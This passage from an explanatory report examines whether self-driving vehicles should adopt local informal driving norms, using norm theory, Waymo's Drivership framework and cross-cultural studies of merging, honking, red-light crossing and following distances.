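# Should robots and self-driving vehicles follow local informal norms?

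## What is a local norm, and what choice does it put to a machine?

People on the road follow laws, which legislatures write and police and courts enforce. They also follow informal norms, which are unwritten rules of conduct that people in a place expect each other to follow. These norms cover, for example, how small a gap a driver may take, what a tap on the horn means, and who waits when two cars meet in a narrow street. They vary between countries and even between cities, and newcomers tend to learn them slowly, by making mistakes.

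An embodied agent is a machine that acts in physical space among people, such as a self-driving car, a delivery robot or a household robot. Its developers can deploy the same software in many places at once. Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, is preparing services in Madrid and in Toronto, where it plans to carry its first riders in 2028, and has also named Singapore as a destination. Somebody has to decide whether its cars will drive the same way in all these places or adopt the habits of each.

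### One merge, two cities

Suppose a lane ends in dense, slow traffic, and a car has to merge into a queue with little room between bumpers. In one city, the merging driver angles the car toward a gap and keeps rolling, the driver behind eases off the accelerator, and both treat this as normal. In another city, the merging driver signals and waits alongside until somebody drops back to offer a space.

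If the two merging drivers swapped cities, the one who pushes in would alarm people in the second city. The driver behind would brake hard and lean on the horn, and the cars further back would brake too. The driver who waits would get nowhere in the first city. The queue would close up, because people there assume that anyone who wanted to come in would already be doing so. A car pushing in can follow exactly the same path in both cities, but the driver behind expects it only in the first.

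The two cities are a simplification, but people who build automated vehicles report the same contrast between real regions. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, observe that a lane change which passes for an aggressive "cut-off" in one region may be expected and necessary in another. A shared written rule need not remove the difference. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *INTERACTION Dataset*, recorded merging traffic on a German city street and at a Chinese motorway entrance. The same "zipper" rule applied at both sites, and speeds were similar when traffic was heavy, yet the researchers describe the driving cultures of the countries they filmed as remarkably distinct. (A street and a motorway entrance are not the same road, so not every difference between the two recordings need come from culture.)

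People in the same place also behave differently from one another. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020) studied one kind of congested motorway on-ramp and found that merging cars travelled 27.5 metres to complete the move beside a "rude" driver and 18.4 metres beside a courteous one. A local norm is a tendency in a population, so a merging car still has to deal with the particular driver next to it.

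### Law, convention and social norm

Written law is the easiest kind of rule to recognise because an authority enacts it and formal penalties back it. It also binds automated vehicles, which are vehicles driven by software, with or without a person on board who could take over. California requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles comply with the state's Vehicle Code and local regulations, except where the safety of occupants or other road users demands otherwise.

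Drivers' habits can add to the law or conflict with it. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define driving culture as an informal, collective pattern of behaviour among local drivers, and add that it sometimes contradicts the regulations. In a small example from the on-ramp recordings, some drivers finished merging beyond the end of the ramp, across an area of solid white lines that cars may not usually enter. The researchers still class such a merge as courteous because it was quick and hardly disturbed the traffic behind.

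A convention is a shared solution to a coordination problem, which each person follows because the others do. Driving on the left is the standard example. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known definition in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out. A regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. If all but one person conform, everyone must prefer that the last one conform too. There must also be an alternative regularity that people would have preferred on the same terms if the others had been following it instead. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis later loosened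 the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

The merge fits this pattern fairly well. Each driver wants to go first, but both would prefer either order to a collision or a standstill. The payoffs below come from an example in the encyclopedia where two people must decide who calls back after their phone call drops. The merging driver's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Driver in the queue goes | Driver in the queue gives way |
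|---|---|---|
| Merging driver goes | 0, 0 (collision) | 2, 1 |
| Merging driver gives way | 1, 2 | 0, 0 (standstill) |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither driver would gain by being the only one to act differently: the merging driver goes and the other gives way, or the reverse. Each city has settled on a different one. A driver who follows one city's habit in the other ends up in a collision or a standstill, both of which are zeros in the table. A collision is far worse than a standstill, but giving it a lower number would not change which outcomes are stable.

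A convention can be stable even if one side dislikes it. Robert Sugden, an economist, has argued that conventions can also arise in contests such as the game of "Chicken", where a habit settles who backs down even though that person would rather the other did. Lewis's definition excludes such habits, because a person who keeps to one does not want everyone else to keep to it too. A city where drivers push in may be closer to Sugden's account than to Lewis's, since people there can yield every day and resent it.

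A social norm adds an "ought". In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri (2006) counts a rule as a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to the situation, and would prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others expect them to follow it, possibly with sanctions for those who don't. This definition ties every norm to a population, so the same rule can be a norm in one place and not in another. Unlike a convention, which exists only while people keep to it, a social norm can exist while nobody follows it, because people may be willing to follow it only if they hold beliefs about others that the facts don't currently support.

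Social norms deal with situations in which self-interest conflicts with the common good. In Bicchieri's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. When there is a long queue for a motorway exit and an empty lane beside it, driving up the empty lane and cutting in at the front is defection, and it gives a driver the higher payoff whatever the other driver does. Someone who follows a norm of queueing ranks mutual restraint first instead, but only while expecting restraint from others. After watching enough cars drive past, the same person may return to the original ranking, in which cutting in while others wait comes first.

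Bicchieri explains why traffic blurs the line between convention and norm. A stockbroker who ignores the trading floor's hand signals loses a sale and harms nobody else, but a driver who ignores the rules of the road endangers other people, who come to prefer that everybody conform and blame those who don't. The merge is therefore partly a convention, which requires only that both drivers expect the same one to go first, and partly a norm, which also gives people grounds to complain when a driver breaks it.

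### What people expect and what they think right

The two beliefs in Bicchieri's definition are called empirical and normative expectations. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others will do. A normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, describe normative expectations as second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about other people's beliefs.

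What people do and what others think they should do often coincide. For example, people think infants should ride in car seats, and Fraade-Blanar and colleagues cite a 2021 American survey in which 98.8% of children under the age of one did. But drivers expect other drivers to speed, even though the norm is to drive at a safe speed, with the posted limit as the reference point. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues point to 12,000 deaths in speed-related crashes in the United States in 2022 as a sign of how common speeding is. The gap is even clearer with drunk driving, since people know that some drivers are drunk but hardly anyone thinks it is acceptable.

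At a busy roundabout recorded by Zhan and colleagues, cars entered in front of others that had the right of way and forced them to stop. The drivers with the right of way mostly seemed to know this might happen and were ready to react, but their readiness doesn't show that they approved.

Conversely, nearly everyone may follow a rule that few people believe in. In Bicchieri's example, women wear a veil because each thinks the others expect it on religious grounds, while many privately dislike the practice and think they are the exception. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A city's drivers might likewise all push in, each supposing that the others are content with it. Researchers would have to survey drivers to learn whether they approve of local driving habits, because a recording of traffic could not show this. Even then, some questions have no settled answer. Fraade-Blanar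 and colleagues give the example of a survey in which 19% of respondents thought talking on a hands-free phone at the wheel was dangerous, while 42% wanted the law to prohibit it.

### Drivership

Waymo has built an account of good driving on these ideas in *Being good (at driving)*. Four of the paper's seven primary authors work for the company and the other three work at American universities. The paper calls good driving "Drivership" and applies the term to both human and automated drivers. On this account, driving is good to the extent that it matches what society expects of drivers. Only normative expectations count, and they must be shared across the society and feasible for a driver to meet. For example, the average passenger car in 2021 needed 132 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour, so nobody can reasonably demand that a driver stop in 75 feet, but a driver who needed 175 would fall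 short of what people expect.

Drivership covers both safety and "socially aware behaviour", meaning customs and courtesies with no clear risk of injury. Safety has priority, so a manoeuvre must be safe to count as good driving, but it need not be courteous.

The authors add a third kind, "furtherance" expectations, which are beliefs about what drivers could do to improve road traffic beyond its present state. In their example of a minor collision on a motorway, people may expect the other driver to flee but think that both drivers ought to pull onto the shoulder. Researchers and police may think it even better for both to leave at the next exit, if the cars can move, because that lowers the chance of a second crash. Different kinds of expectation can also coincide. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership*, a short public summary, gives the example of sober driving, which people think is right and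 which would also make the roads better, even though everyone knows that some drivers are drunk.

The third kind, furtherance expectations, lets the framework account for conduct that is better than what people do or currently ask of each other. Expectations do change. The American seat-belt campaigns of the 1990s and later, for example, changed both what people expected and how many of them buckled up. But furtherance expectations also come from different people. In the collision example, they are held by researchers and police officers, whose view the ordinary motorist may never have heard. They are not binding under the framework. Good driving remains a matter of normative expectations, though furtherance expectations may later become normative.

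The framework doesn't quite settle how a machine should merge. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues tie good driving to the expectations of "society" without specifying whether that means a city, a country or something larger. They acknowledge that local driving culture changes what counts as cutting another driver off, but leave the variation between localities for future discussion. They also set aside where expectations come from, and leave open how far people's expectations of machines should differ from their expectations of human drivers.

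Drivership covers only strong and stable norms, which a majority of the population follows. On a road where most drivers exceed the speed limit, the expectation of keeping to it does not seem to qualify, although speeding is one of the framework's own examples of breaking a norm. A company that applied the framework there would have to choose between what most people do and what most people think drivers should do.

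### Three policies and three tests

The people who build, operate and license these machines have broadly three policies to choose from.

A uniform standard means the machine behaves the same way everywhere, apart from differences in written law. When merging, it would need the same gap and be set to wait just as long in both cities. This has been more a default than a deliberate choice. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists as a shortcoming of most automated vehicles of the time that they were not designed to adjust to different countries' norms.

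Local adaptation means the machine follows the informal norms of the place where it operates. A self-driving car, for example, would push in or wait depending on what local drivers do.

Adaptation within limits means that the machine adjusts its behavior to each place but keeps some safety and legal limits fixed. In the first city, for instance, it might edge into a gap, but it would never come closer to another car than a set distance or cross a solid line.

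The following chapters judge these policies by three tests. One is predictability, which is how well people nearby can predict what the machine will do. Researchers can measure it by comparing the movement other road users would have expected with the vehicle's actual movement, as in the "Surprise" model that Fraade-Blanar and colleagues describe.

Safety concerns the risk of harm to everyone on or near the road, and engineers usually ask whether that risk is unreasonable. The international standard they work from defines unreasonable risk by "valid societal moral concepts" in a given context, so even this test leaves some room for argument about which society's concepts apply.

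A machine's rule of conduct is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept both the rule and the way it was chosen. People may be used to a habit without having good reason to accept it from a machine. For example, a car that speeds along with everyone else surprises nobody, but the people it passes may still object that a company programmed it to break the law.

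## How much do road norms differ between places?

Researchers have compared road behaviour between countries by questioning drivers, watching or filming the street, collecting accounts of what signals mean, and measuring the recorded movements of cars. Nearly all of this work covers what people do or say they do, and very little covers what they expect of each other, so researchers usually have to infer the norm from the behaviour.

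### What drivers say about themselves

The standard survey of driving behaviour is the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, which James Reason and colleagues published in 1990. It asks drivers how often in the past year they did each of a list of bad driving behaviours, from 0 (never) to 5 (nearly all the time). The behaviours are grouped into violations, errors and lapses. Violations are deliberate departures from a rule or from safe practice, such as speeding. Errors are actions that don't go as planned, such as misjudging the speed of an oncoming car while overtaking. Lapses are failures of memory or attention, such as forgetting where one parked, and most do little harm. Later researchers separated "ordinary" violations from "aggressive" ones, which involve hostility to another road user. Violations are the most informative about informal norms, because errors and lapses are unintended and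 other drivers can't plan around them.

*Cross-cultural differences in driving behaviours* (Özkan, Lajunen and colleagues, 2006) compared 242 drivers from each of six countries, matched for age and sex. It left out lapses. The averages below are adjusted for age, sex and mileage, and the last column gives the share of the variation in answers explained by country.

| | Finland | Britain | Netherlands | Greece | Turkey | Iran | Share due to country |
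|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive violations | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 1.66 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 12.4% |
| Ordinary violations | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.21 | 3.8% |
| Errors | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 1.02 | 10.9% |
| Sounding the horn in annoyance | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.07 | 2.39 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 12.4% |
| Speeding on a motorway | 2.16 | 2.41 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 10.4% |
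| Pushing in at the last minute | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.15 | 5.2% |
| Forcing a way out of a junction | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 5.5% |

Greek, Turkish and Iranian drivers reported more aggression than the other three groups, and less speeding on motorways. The two habits most similar to merging in dense traffic did not divide the countries this way. Iranians reported the most pushing in and Greeks the least, though Finns barely differed from Greeks. British drivers reported the most pulling out of junctions so far that a driver with right of way has to stop, closely followed by Iranians. Country accounts for at most about an eighth of the variation in any habit, so two drivers from the same country can easily differ more than the averages of two countries do.

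The speeding result seems odd given the countries' death rates. In 2001 Turkey had 73 road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres and Greece had 26.7, compared with 7.5 to 9.1 in Britain, the Netherlands and Finland. Özkan and colleagues suggest that northern drivers may really speed more, or that strong enforcement makes them more aware of their speeding. Traffic on many Turkish roads flows much faster than the limit, and a driver who keeps up with it may not think of this as an offence. If so, self-reports are least reliable where an informal norm is strongest, because people stop noticing a habit that everyone around them shares.

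Answers to the horn question are hard to compare across countries. According to Özkan and colleagues, honking is a sign of aggression in Scandinavia, while drivers in southern Europe and Iran also use the horn for other messages, such as thanking someone. The researchers checked whether answers grouped together in each country as they did in Britain, using an index on which 1 means an identical pattern and values below 0.85 or 0.90 count as a mismatch. Ordinary violations scored between 0.91 and 0.94 everywhere, but aggressive violations scored 0.69 in Finland and 0.59 in Greece. The aggressive violations scale, on which the countries differ most, therefore seems to measure different things in different countries.

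The samples also varied in quality. The Greek respondents came from Crete, and research assistants recruited some of the Iranian respondents through their own acquaintances.

Later surveys have found much the same patterns. *Safety Culture Among Private and Professional Drivers* describes a 2011 comparison of four countries that found more aggressive violations in Greece and Turkey than in Sweden and Finland. *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the same comparison, Greek and Turkish drivers again admitted to the least motorway speeding. It also cites a 32-country survey in which over 55% of respondents in Europe and North America reported speeding, a higher share than in Africa or in Asia and Oceania. This agreement shows that drivers' answers are stable but not that they are true, since all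 these surveys rely on drivers' own accounts and would share the same bias.

The link between driving habits and crashes also varies between countries. In the six-country study, each additional point on the aggression scale was associated with 46% more accidents among Finnish drivers and 25% more among Iranian drivers. In Britain, Greece and the Netherlands, none of the three scales predicted a driver's accidents.

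In Qatar, drivers of different origins can be compared on the same roads. Bener, Verjee and colleagues (2013), in *A Cross "Ethnical" Comparison of the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ)*, had nurses interview 1,824 drivers at health centres there: 471 Qataris, 445 Jordanians, 461 people from the Indian subcontinent and 447 Filipinos. Qataris scored highest on every violation, and Filipinos scored lowest on nearly all of them. The average scores for crossing a junction after the light had turned red were 1.49 for Qataris, 1.31 for drivers from the subcontinent, 1.12 for Jordanians and 0.54 for Filipinos.

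One question was about merging, specifically how often drivers stay in a lane they know will close ahead and then force their way into the next one at the last minute. Qataris averaged 1.55, the subcontinental and Jordanian groups 1.27 and 1.26, and Filipinos 1.10. But the standard deviation within each group, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average, was between 1.28 and 1.57, about three times the gap between the highest and lowest group averages.

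All four groups drove under the same law and police force, so neither can easily explain the gaps. Education might explain some of them, because 59.5% of the Filipinos had a university degree, compared with 17% to 20% in each of the other groups, and the researchers adjusted for age, sex and mileage but not for education. Foreign workers may also have more to lose than citizens from trouble with the police, although this would not explain why Jordanians and Filipinos differ.

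Asking drivers about their own conduct doesn't show what they think matters. Farooq, Moslem and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Importance of Driver Behavior Criteria Related to Road Safety*, asked experienced drivers in Hungary, Turkey, Pakistan and China to compare kinds of bad driving by their importance for safety. On the most detailed list, drivers in Pakistan and China ranked failing to yield to pedestrians first, while those in Hungary and Turkey ranked drink-driving first. Agreement between the four rankings was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. These rankings are still personal opinions and not quite normative expectations.

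### What happens at crossings and junctions

Pedestrians in Strasbourg, France, cross on red far more often than those in Nagoya, Japan. In *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017) recorded people at three crossings in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya. They analysed 5,445 crossings, excluding cyclists and visible tourists. Pedestrians crossed on red in 41.9% of the Strasbourg cases and 2.1% of the Nagoya cases. These figures include many people who arrived when the light was already green and had no chance to break the rule. Among those who arrived on red, 76.3% in Strasbourg and 5.7% in Nagoya crossed before the light changed.

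The sites were fairly similar. All had a speed limit of 50 km/h, and three of the four Nagoya crossings were no wider than the narrower ones in Strasbourg. People were less likely to cross on red where there were more lanes, but differences in width could hardly explain a gap this large.

Pedestrians were also less likely to cross illegally when other people were near. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, 67% of French pedestrians and 6.9% of Japanese pedestrians crossed illegally when nobody else was near. Both rates were higher than the overall rates, and the presence of others reduced illegal crossing proportionally more in Japan. Pelé and colleagues think that Japanese pedestrians fear criticism more than a fine, which would make waiting a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. Video can't confirm this, though, and the study didn't measure how strictly the police in either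 city enforce the rule.

The recordings also come from only two cities, Strasbourg and Nagoya, and the researchers call for more elsewhere in both countries. They note that road death rates were similar, at 5.5 per 100,000 inhabitants in France and 4.7 in Japan. Those are national figures for all road users, so they are weak evidence of whether crossing on red is any safer in France.

Drivers also depart from the rules at junctions, and they differ markedly even within one country. In much of Europe, a driver at a junction without signs must yield to traffic from the right. In a Swedish survey, 1,276 drivers said how often they would yield in ten imagined encounters where this rule applied. Their answers depended on the direction the other car came from, as the rule requires, but also on how wide the roads were and what the other driver was doing. One group said they almost always yielded,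 another said they rarely did, a third said they mostly followed the rule, and a fourth gave answers that varied from junction to junction. *Driver Interaction* (Björklund, 2005), a doctoral thesis that also includes a small field study, concludes that drivers combine the formal rules with informal ones based on road design and how others behave.

For *Road Safety Differences Between Priority-Controlled Intersections and Right-Hand Priority Intersections*, De Ceunynck, Polders and colleagues recorded 483 encounters between pairs of vehicles at two junctions in the Belgian province of Limburg. The junctions had the same road widths and speed limit and similar amounts of traffic. Drivers took priority that wasn't theirs in 8% of encounters at the junction with yield signs and 27% at the one where drivers had to yield to traffic from the right.

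Two informal rules seem to explain many of the violations. At the junction without signs, one road carried about nine times as much traffic as the other, and drivers treated it as the main road although it had no such legal status. At both junctions, drivers without priority were more likely to go first if they had arrived first, which De Ceunynck and colleagues describe as partly a matter of "first come, first served". They point out that an encounter can become dangerous when one driver follows the formal rule and the other follows the informal one. Even an automated vehicle used only in Belgium could have such an encounter at the Limburg junction if it were programmed with only the written rule.

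In some places, drivers don't reliably follow road signs. *Yielding behaviour and interaction at bicycle crossings*, a field study of 25 crossings in Swedish cities, reports preliminary results in which 30% of drivers failed to yield to cyclists where signs and markings required it. Fewer drivers yielded where cars were moving faster.

The gap that drivers accept also depends on the junction. In *An invariant may drive the decision to encroach at unsignalized intersections*, Smith, Thome and colleagues measured how much room was left when drivers turned across other traffic. At a given junction it was almost the same in every situation, although they had expected it to vary widely, and it differed from one junction to another. Local knowledge of this kind is specific to a junction, and a national average would hide it.

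Comparisons of merging between countries are scarce. In 2024, Dong and colleagues published a comparison of how German and British drivers communicate by speeding up or slowing down on motorway slip roads. People in Britain most often expected the joining car to accelerate, though slowing down was the second most common answer. People in Germany clearly preferred it to slow down. A car set up for one country could therefore send the wrong message in the other, even though both are rich European countries with good motorways.

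Dong and colleagues also write that Chinese drivers on a main road commonly slow down to let others merge, even when they have the right of way, but that North American drivers seldom do. They cite no study for this, so it should count as an expert's impression.

### What a horn or a flash of the headlights means

Horn and headlight signals could in principle differ completely between places, because they mean only what people agree they mean. Pushing into a gap is less purely a matter of convention, because the movement itself shows where the car is going.

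Dong and colleagues identify three uses of the horn. Drivers honk to deal with traffic, for example to warn of danger or prompt a driver who hasn't noticed the green light; to express anger; and to be sociable, as when they greet or thank each other. According to the paper, honking is very common in India, Thailand and Vietnam, where it serves all three purposes. It is also very common in Italy and Greece, but uncommon in Canada and the United States outside big cities such as New York. It is rarer still in Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries, some of which restrict it by law.

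The accounts of flashing lights vary even more:

| Country | Meaning of a double flash, according to Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Hungary | Thanks, or "I am yielding" |
| Japan | Apology or thanks, sometimes a reminder |
| Italy | Warning to other drivers |
| Germany | Intention to overtake or change lanes |
| United States | Usually an alert to danger, sometimes thanks |
| United Kingdom | Usually a warning, such as that one's own car has a problem |

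This is much weaker evidence than a film of a junction. For horns, the review relies heavily on blogs and travel articles, and it cites no source for most of its entries on lights. It reports finding very few scientific publications on either lights or gestures. Some entries also look unreliable. The British one fits hazard lights better than headlights, and the table does not specify which lights it means. Another table in the same review lists flashed high beams in parts of Italy as a greeting or thanks, which fits poorly with the warning above. A Hawaiian hand sign appears under the United States and also under Japan, as a way to say thank you.

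Even within one country, drivers seem to interpret the same signal differently. *A wave, a honk, or a headlight flash?* (Haghani, 2025) describes an Australian survey of 2,000 drivers. Two-thirds took a headlight flash as a warning of police or speed cameras ahead, but almost 10% took it as an invitation to go. A driver who flashes to warn of police could therefore prompt roughly one in ten other drivers to pull out. The horn was also ambiguous, since most respondents used it as a gentle prompt but about a quarter admitted to honking in frustration.

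A second Australian survey, also of 2,000 people, comes close to separating normative from empirical expectations. About 90% of respondents knew they should wave in thanks when somebody gives way to them, and about 60% said they always did. A machine that learned only from watching drivers would learn how often they wave, but might not learn that they should.

The evidence on horns is better than the evidence on lights because it doesn't come from the review alone. In the six-country questionnaire, Greek, Turkish and Iranian drivers reported using the horn more than Finnish, British and Dutch drivers, even when the question was only about honking in annoyance. Drivers in Qatar reported using it about as much, with scores from 1.45 among Filipinos to 2.21 among Qataris. It therefore seems fairly safe to say that drivers honk more in some countries than in others, but what a particular honk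 means to the person who hears it is far less certain.

### How closely cars follow each other

With recorded trajectories, researchers don't have to rely on drivers' descriptions of their own driving. Cameras or sensors log each car's position many times a second, and researchers can use these records to calculate how much room drivers leave. *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Car-Following Dynamics* (Taourarti, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to ten public datasets from several countries, covering motorways and city streets.

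The study examined the distance to the car in front and two measures derived from it. Time headway is roughly that distance divided by the following car's speed, which is how long that car would take to reach the leader's current position. Time to collision is the distance divided by the difference in speed, which is how long the two cars would take to touch if neither changed speed. The distributions from different countries overlapped a good deal, but both time measures differed significantly. In the Chinese data, cars kept the shortest distances in every scenario, yet the time to collision was high, at around 16 seconds.

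These two findings are compatible. A car 8 metres behind another and closing at half a metre per second would reach it in 16 seconds. A car 40 metres behind and closing at 5 metres per second would reach it in 8. Someone used to longer gaps might find the first car alarming, although it is the less urgent case when measured by time to contact.

Taourarti and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pattern may reflect a distinct approach to risk, but dense traffic could also produce it. When a road is full, cars bunch together and move at nearly the same speed, whatever their drivers prefer. Separating the two explanations would require comparing roads with the same density and speed in each country.

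The researchers also fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to American data. This standard formula uses a car's speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing to predict how the car will accelerate or brake. Its settings include the driver's preferred speed and time gap. The fitted model did markedly worse on data from other countries.

That is a practical warning against exporting a car's settings unchanged. It is less useful as evidence about culture, because a model fitted to one kind of road may also fail on another kind in the same country. Lu and colleagues, who trained an algorithm on German, Chinese and American motorway recordings, have the same difficulty working out what the differences consist of.

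### How much of this is culture?

Countries differ in their roads, traffic, vehicles and policing as well as in their customs, and most of the studies above compare all of these at once. For example, Dong and colleagues cite European figures in which almost 40% of drivers in Cyprus, Slovenia and the United Kingdom believed that the police checked them for speeding often or always, against around 5% in Sweden, Denmark and Italy. A driver who moves from one group of countries to the other might well change speed because of enforcement, without adopting local customs.

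A better test compares people of different backgrounds under the same law. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Ethnic cultural influences on driving risk*, attempted this in the Chinese province of Guangdong, which has three large groups with their own dialects: Cantonese, Hakka and Hoklo. They used police records of 579 crashes, involving 834 drivers, in Cantonese areas between 2006 and 2010, and inferred each driver's cultural background from the dialect of their home region. Hakka drivers were fully or mainly responsible in 59.0% of cases, Hoklo drivers in 53.1% and Cantonese drivers in 33.1%.

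These percentages are not directly comparable. Zhang and Chen included two-vehicle crashes between a Cantonese driver and a driver from one of the other groups, but they counted single-vehicle crashes only for Hakka and Hoklo drivers. The totals imply that more than half of the crashes were single-vehicle crashes, in which there is no other driver to blame. The groups also used different vehicles, with about 56% of the Cantonese on motorcycles, compared with about 31% of the others. Only the Cantonese were driving in their home area, so unfamiliar roads could explain part of the gap.

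The same conditions affected the groups differently. In bad weather, the odds of being at fault fell by about 65% for Cantonese drivers and rose by about half for Hakka drivers, though the Hakka estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that one set of risk factors fitted all three groups. Zhang and Chen attribute the weather result to geography, arguing that the Cantonese and the Hoklo have "marine cultures" used to coastal storms, while the Hakka come from inland mountains. But the odds for Hoklo drivers also rose by nearly half in bad weather, the opposite of what this theory predicts. That estimate is also too imprecise to refute the theory, but it doesn't support it.

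Zhang and Chen concede that the dialect regions differ in urbanisation, terrain and perhaps enforcement, and that their findings may partly reflect this. They reply that long exposure to a place can itself turn into culture. That may be true, but it makes culture very hard to separate from roads, which weakens the claim that the study does so. The study does show that even a province can be too large a unit for describing how people drive. The Qatari survey found differences between groups on the same roads, and the Belgian observers found differences between two junctions with the same law and local population.

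The same driving behaviour can have different causes, and the cause matters for how a machine should adapt. If people in a city follow closely because the roads are full, the car should respond to traffic density and needs no special setting for that city. If they yield to the busier road wherever signs are missing, the car needs to recognise that kind of junction. Only a difference that remains between similar roads in similar traffic is a reason to adapt the car to the place itself.

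The red-light difference between Strasbourg and Nagoya comes closest to meeting this standard. It is very large, it was directly observed, and street width and speed limits cannot explain it, although policing might. The difference in how often drivers use the horn is reasonably well established, since several kinds of source support it. Following distances differ between the recordings, but it is unclear how much of that is due to drivers and how much to traffic. The evidence that headlight flashes have national meanings is little more than anecdote.

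Merging is among the least studied parts of driving, though it is where a wrong guess leads most directly to a standstill or a collision. Questionnaires show modest differences between countries, but these don't separate pushy countries from polite ones, and the comparison of German and British slip roads covers only two places. A company that wanted its cars to merge like drivers in Madrid or Toronto would find little published research and would probably have to record the traffic there itself.

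## Do people want machines to drive the way they do?

Surveys and workshops give some evidence of whether drivers approve of their local habits and whether they would want a machine to copy them. A company could not learn this by recording traffic in Madrid or Toronto. The surveys and workshops cover speeding, phone use and red lights much better than merging.

### Practice and approval

The broadest recent evidence comes from ESRA, the E-Survey of Road Users' Attitudes. *Measuring road safety performance and culture* (Pires, Meesmann and colleagues, 2025) reports its third edition, in which more than 37,000 people in 39 countries answered the same questions in 2023. Drivers said how often they had done certain things in the past 30 days. All respondents, including people who don't drive, rated how acceptable they personally found those things, from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable).

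Depending on the region, between 37% and 47% of drivers had exceeded the speed limit in a built-up area at least once that month, and between 22% and 32% had used a mobile phone at the wheel. Fewer than 5% of respondents found such behaviour acceptable. Individual countries differed far more than regions did:

| Did this at least once in 30 days | Speeding in a built-up area | Talking on a hand-held phone while driving | Crossing on red as a pedestrian |
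|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 76.1% | 44.4% | 54.2% |
| France | 48.0% | 22.1% | 51.0% |
| Germany | 47.6% | 17.4% | 33.3% |
| Japan | 49.7% | 13.3% | 37.1% |
| Thailand | 40.0% | 51.8% | 37.7% |
| Turkey | 22.0% | 31.1% | 36.4% |

If approval in each country were close to the overall figure, the share of people who speed would exceed the share who approve by at least 71 percentage points in Finland and 17 in Turkey. For hand-held phone use, the gap would be at least 46 points in Thailand and 8 in Japan. Approval may well be higher where more people speed, but Finnish approval would have to be about fifteen times the overall rate to close the gap.

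The way ESRA counts answers makes the gap look wider than it is. A driver who sped once in a month counts as someone who speeds, but only a 4 or a 5 counts as finding it acceptable, so a person who picks 3 is grouped with those who disapprove. The red-light column has the same problem. Japan's 37% can be consistent with the Nagoya recordings, where only 2% of crossings were on red, because someone who crosses on red once in fifty times would still answer yes in most months. People may also give the answer they think sounds responsible.

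Even allowing generously for all this, a car that matched local speeds in town would be doing something few people say is acceptable. But ESRA's acceptability question measures personal opinions, not normative expectations. A Finnish driver could disapprove of speeding and still think that everyone else is fine with it.

The behaviours in the table also all break a rule. Approval may be quite different for manners, such as how to merge or when to honk, where the law often leaves room for choice. In the Australian survey on thank-you waves, for example, the gap between what people thought they should do and what they said they did was much smaller.

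### How a habit lasts without approval

Drivers seem to be influenced more by what they think others do than by what they think others approve of. Harith and Mahmud (2020), in *The Relationship between Norms and Risky Driving Behavior*, reviewed 27 studies from 12 countries. Psychologists call a perception of what others do a descriptive norm and a perception of what others approve of an injunctive norm. These correspond roughly to empirical and normative expectations. Five of the studies measured both, and in all five the descriptive norm had the stronger link with how people drove or meant to drive. The table gives the correlations from four of them, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

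| Drivers and behaviour | What others approve of | What others do |
|---|---|---|
| Young French drivers, intention to speed | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| American residents, speeding | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Ugandan drivers, obeying traffic rules | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Iranian drivers, intention to obey traffic rules | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The fifth study asked young French drivers separately about their mothers, fathers, male friends and female friends. The drivers' intention to speed was more closely linked to what each of these people did than to what they approved of, although the difference was tiny for female friends (0.26 against 0.24).

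This fits Bicchieri's emphasis on empirical expectations. It would also explain how most drivers in a city can speed while few defend it. But the studies collected their data at a single point in time, mostly from drivers' reports about themselves, and the influence could run the other way, since people who speed may like to think that everybody does. Conscience matters too. Among English speeding offenders, later speeding was more strongly linked to a sense of moral obligation (−0.48) than to the behaviour of others (0.37).

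Harith and Mahmud's evidence is mainly European, with seven of the 27 studies from France and five from the United Kingdom. Two Taiwanese studies found no significant link between risky driving and what family and friends want, which Harith and Mahmud attribute to culture. But a Malaysian study of motorcycle helmets found a clear link (0.40), so if culture is the reason, it doesn't apply across Asia.

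### Whose norm is it?

British researchers have some evidence that people in the same place don't agree on how to drive, although the phrase "local norm" suggests that they do. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, automated vehicles in Great Britain must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and the government wanted to know what the public thinks those words mean. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately.

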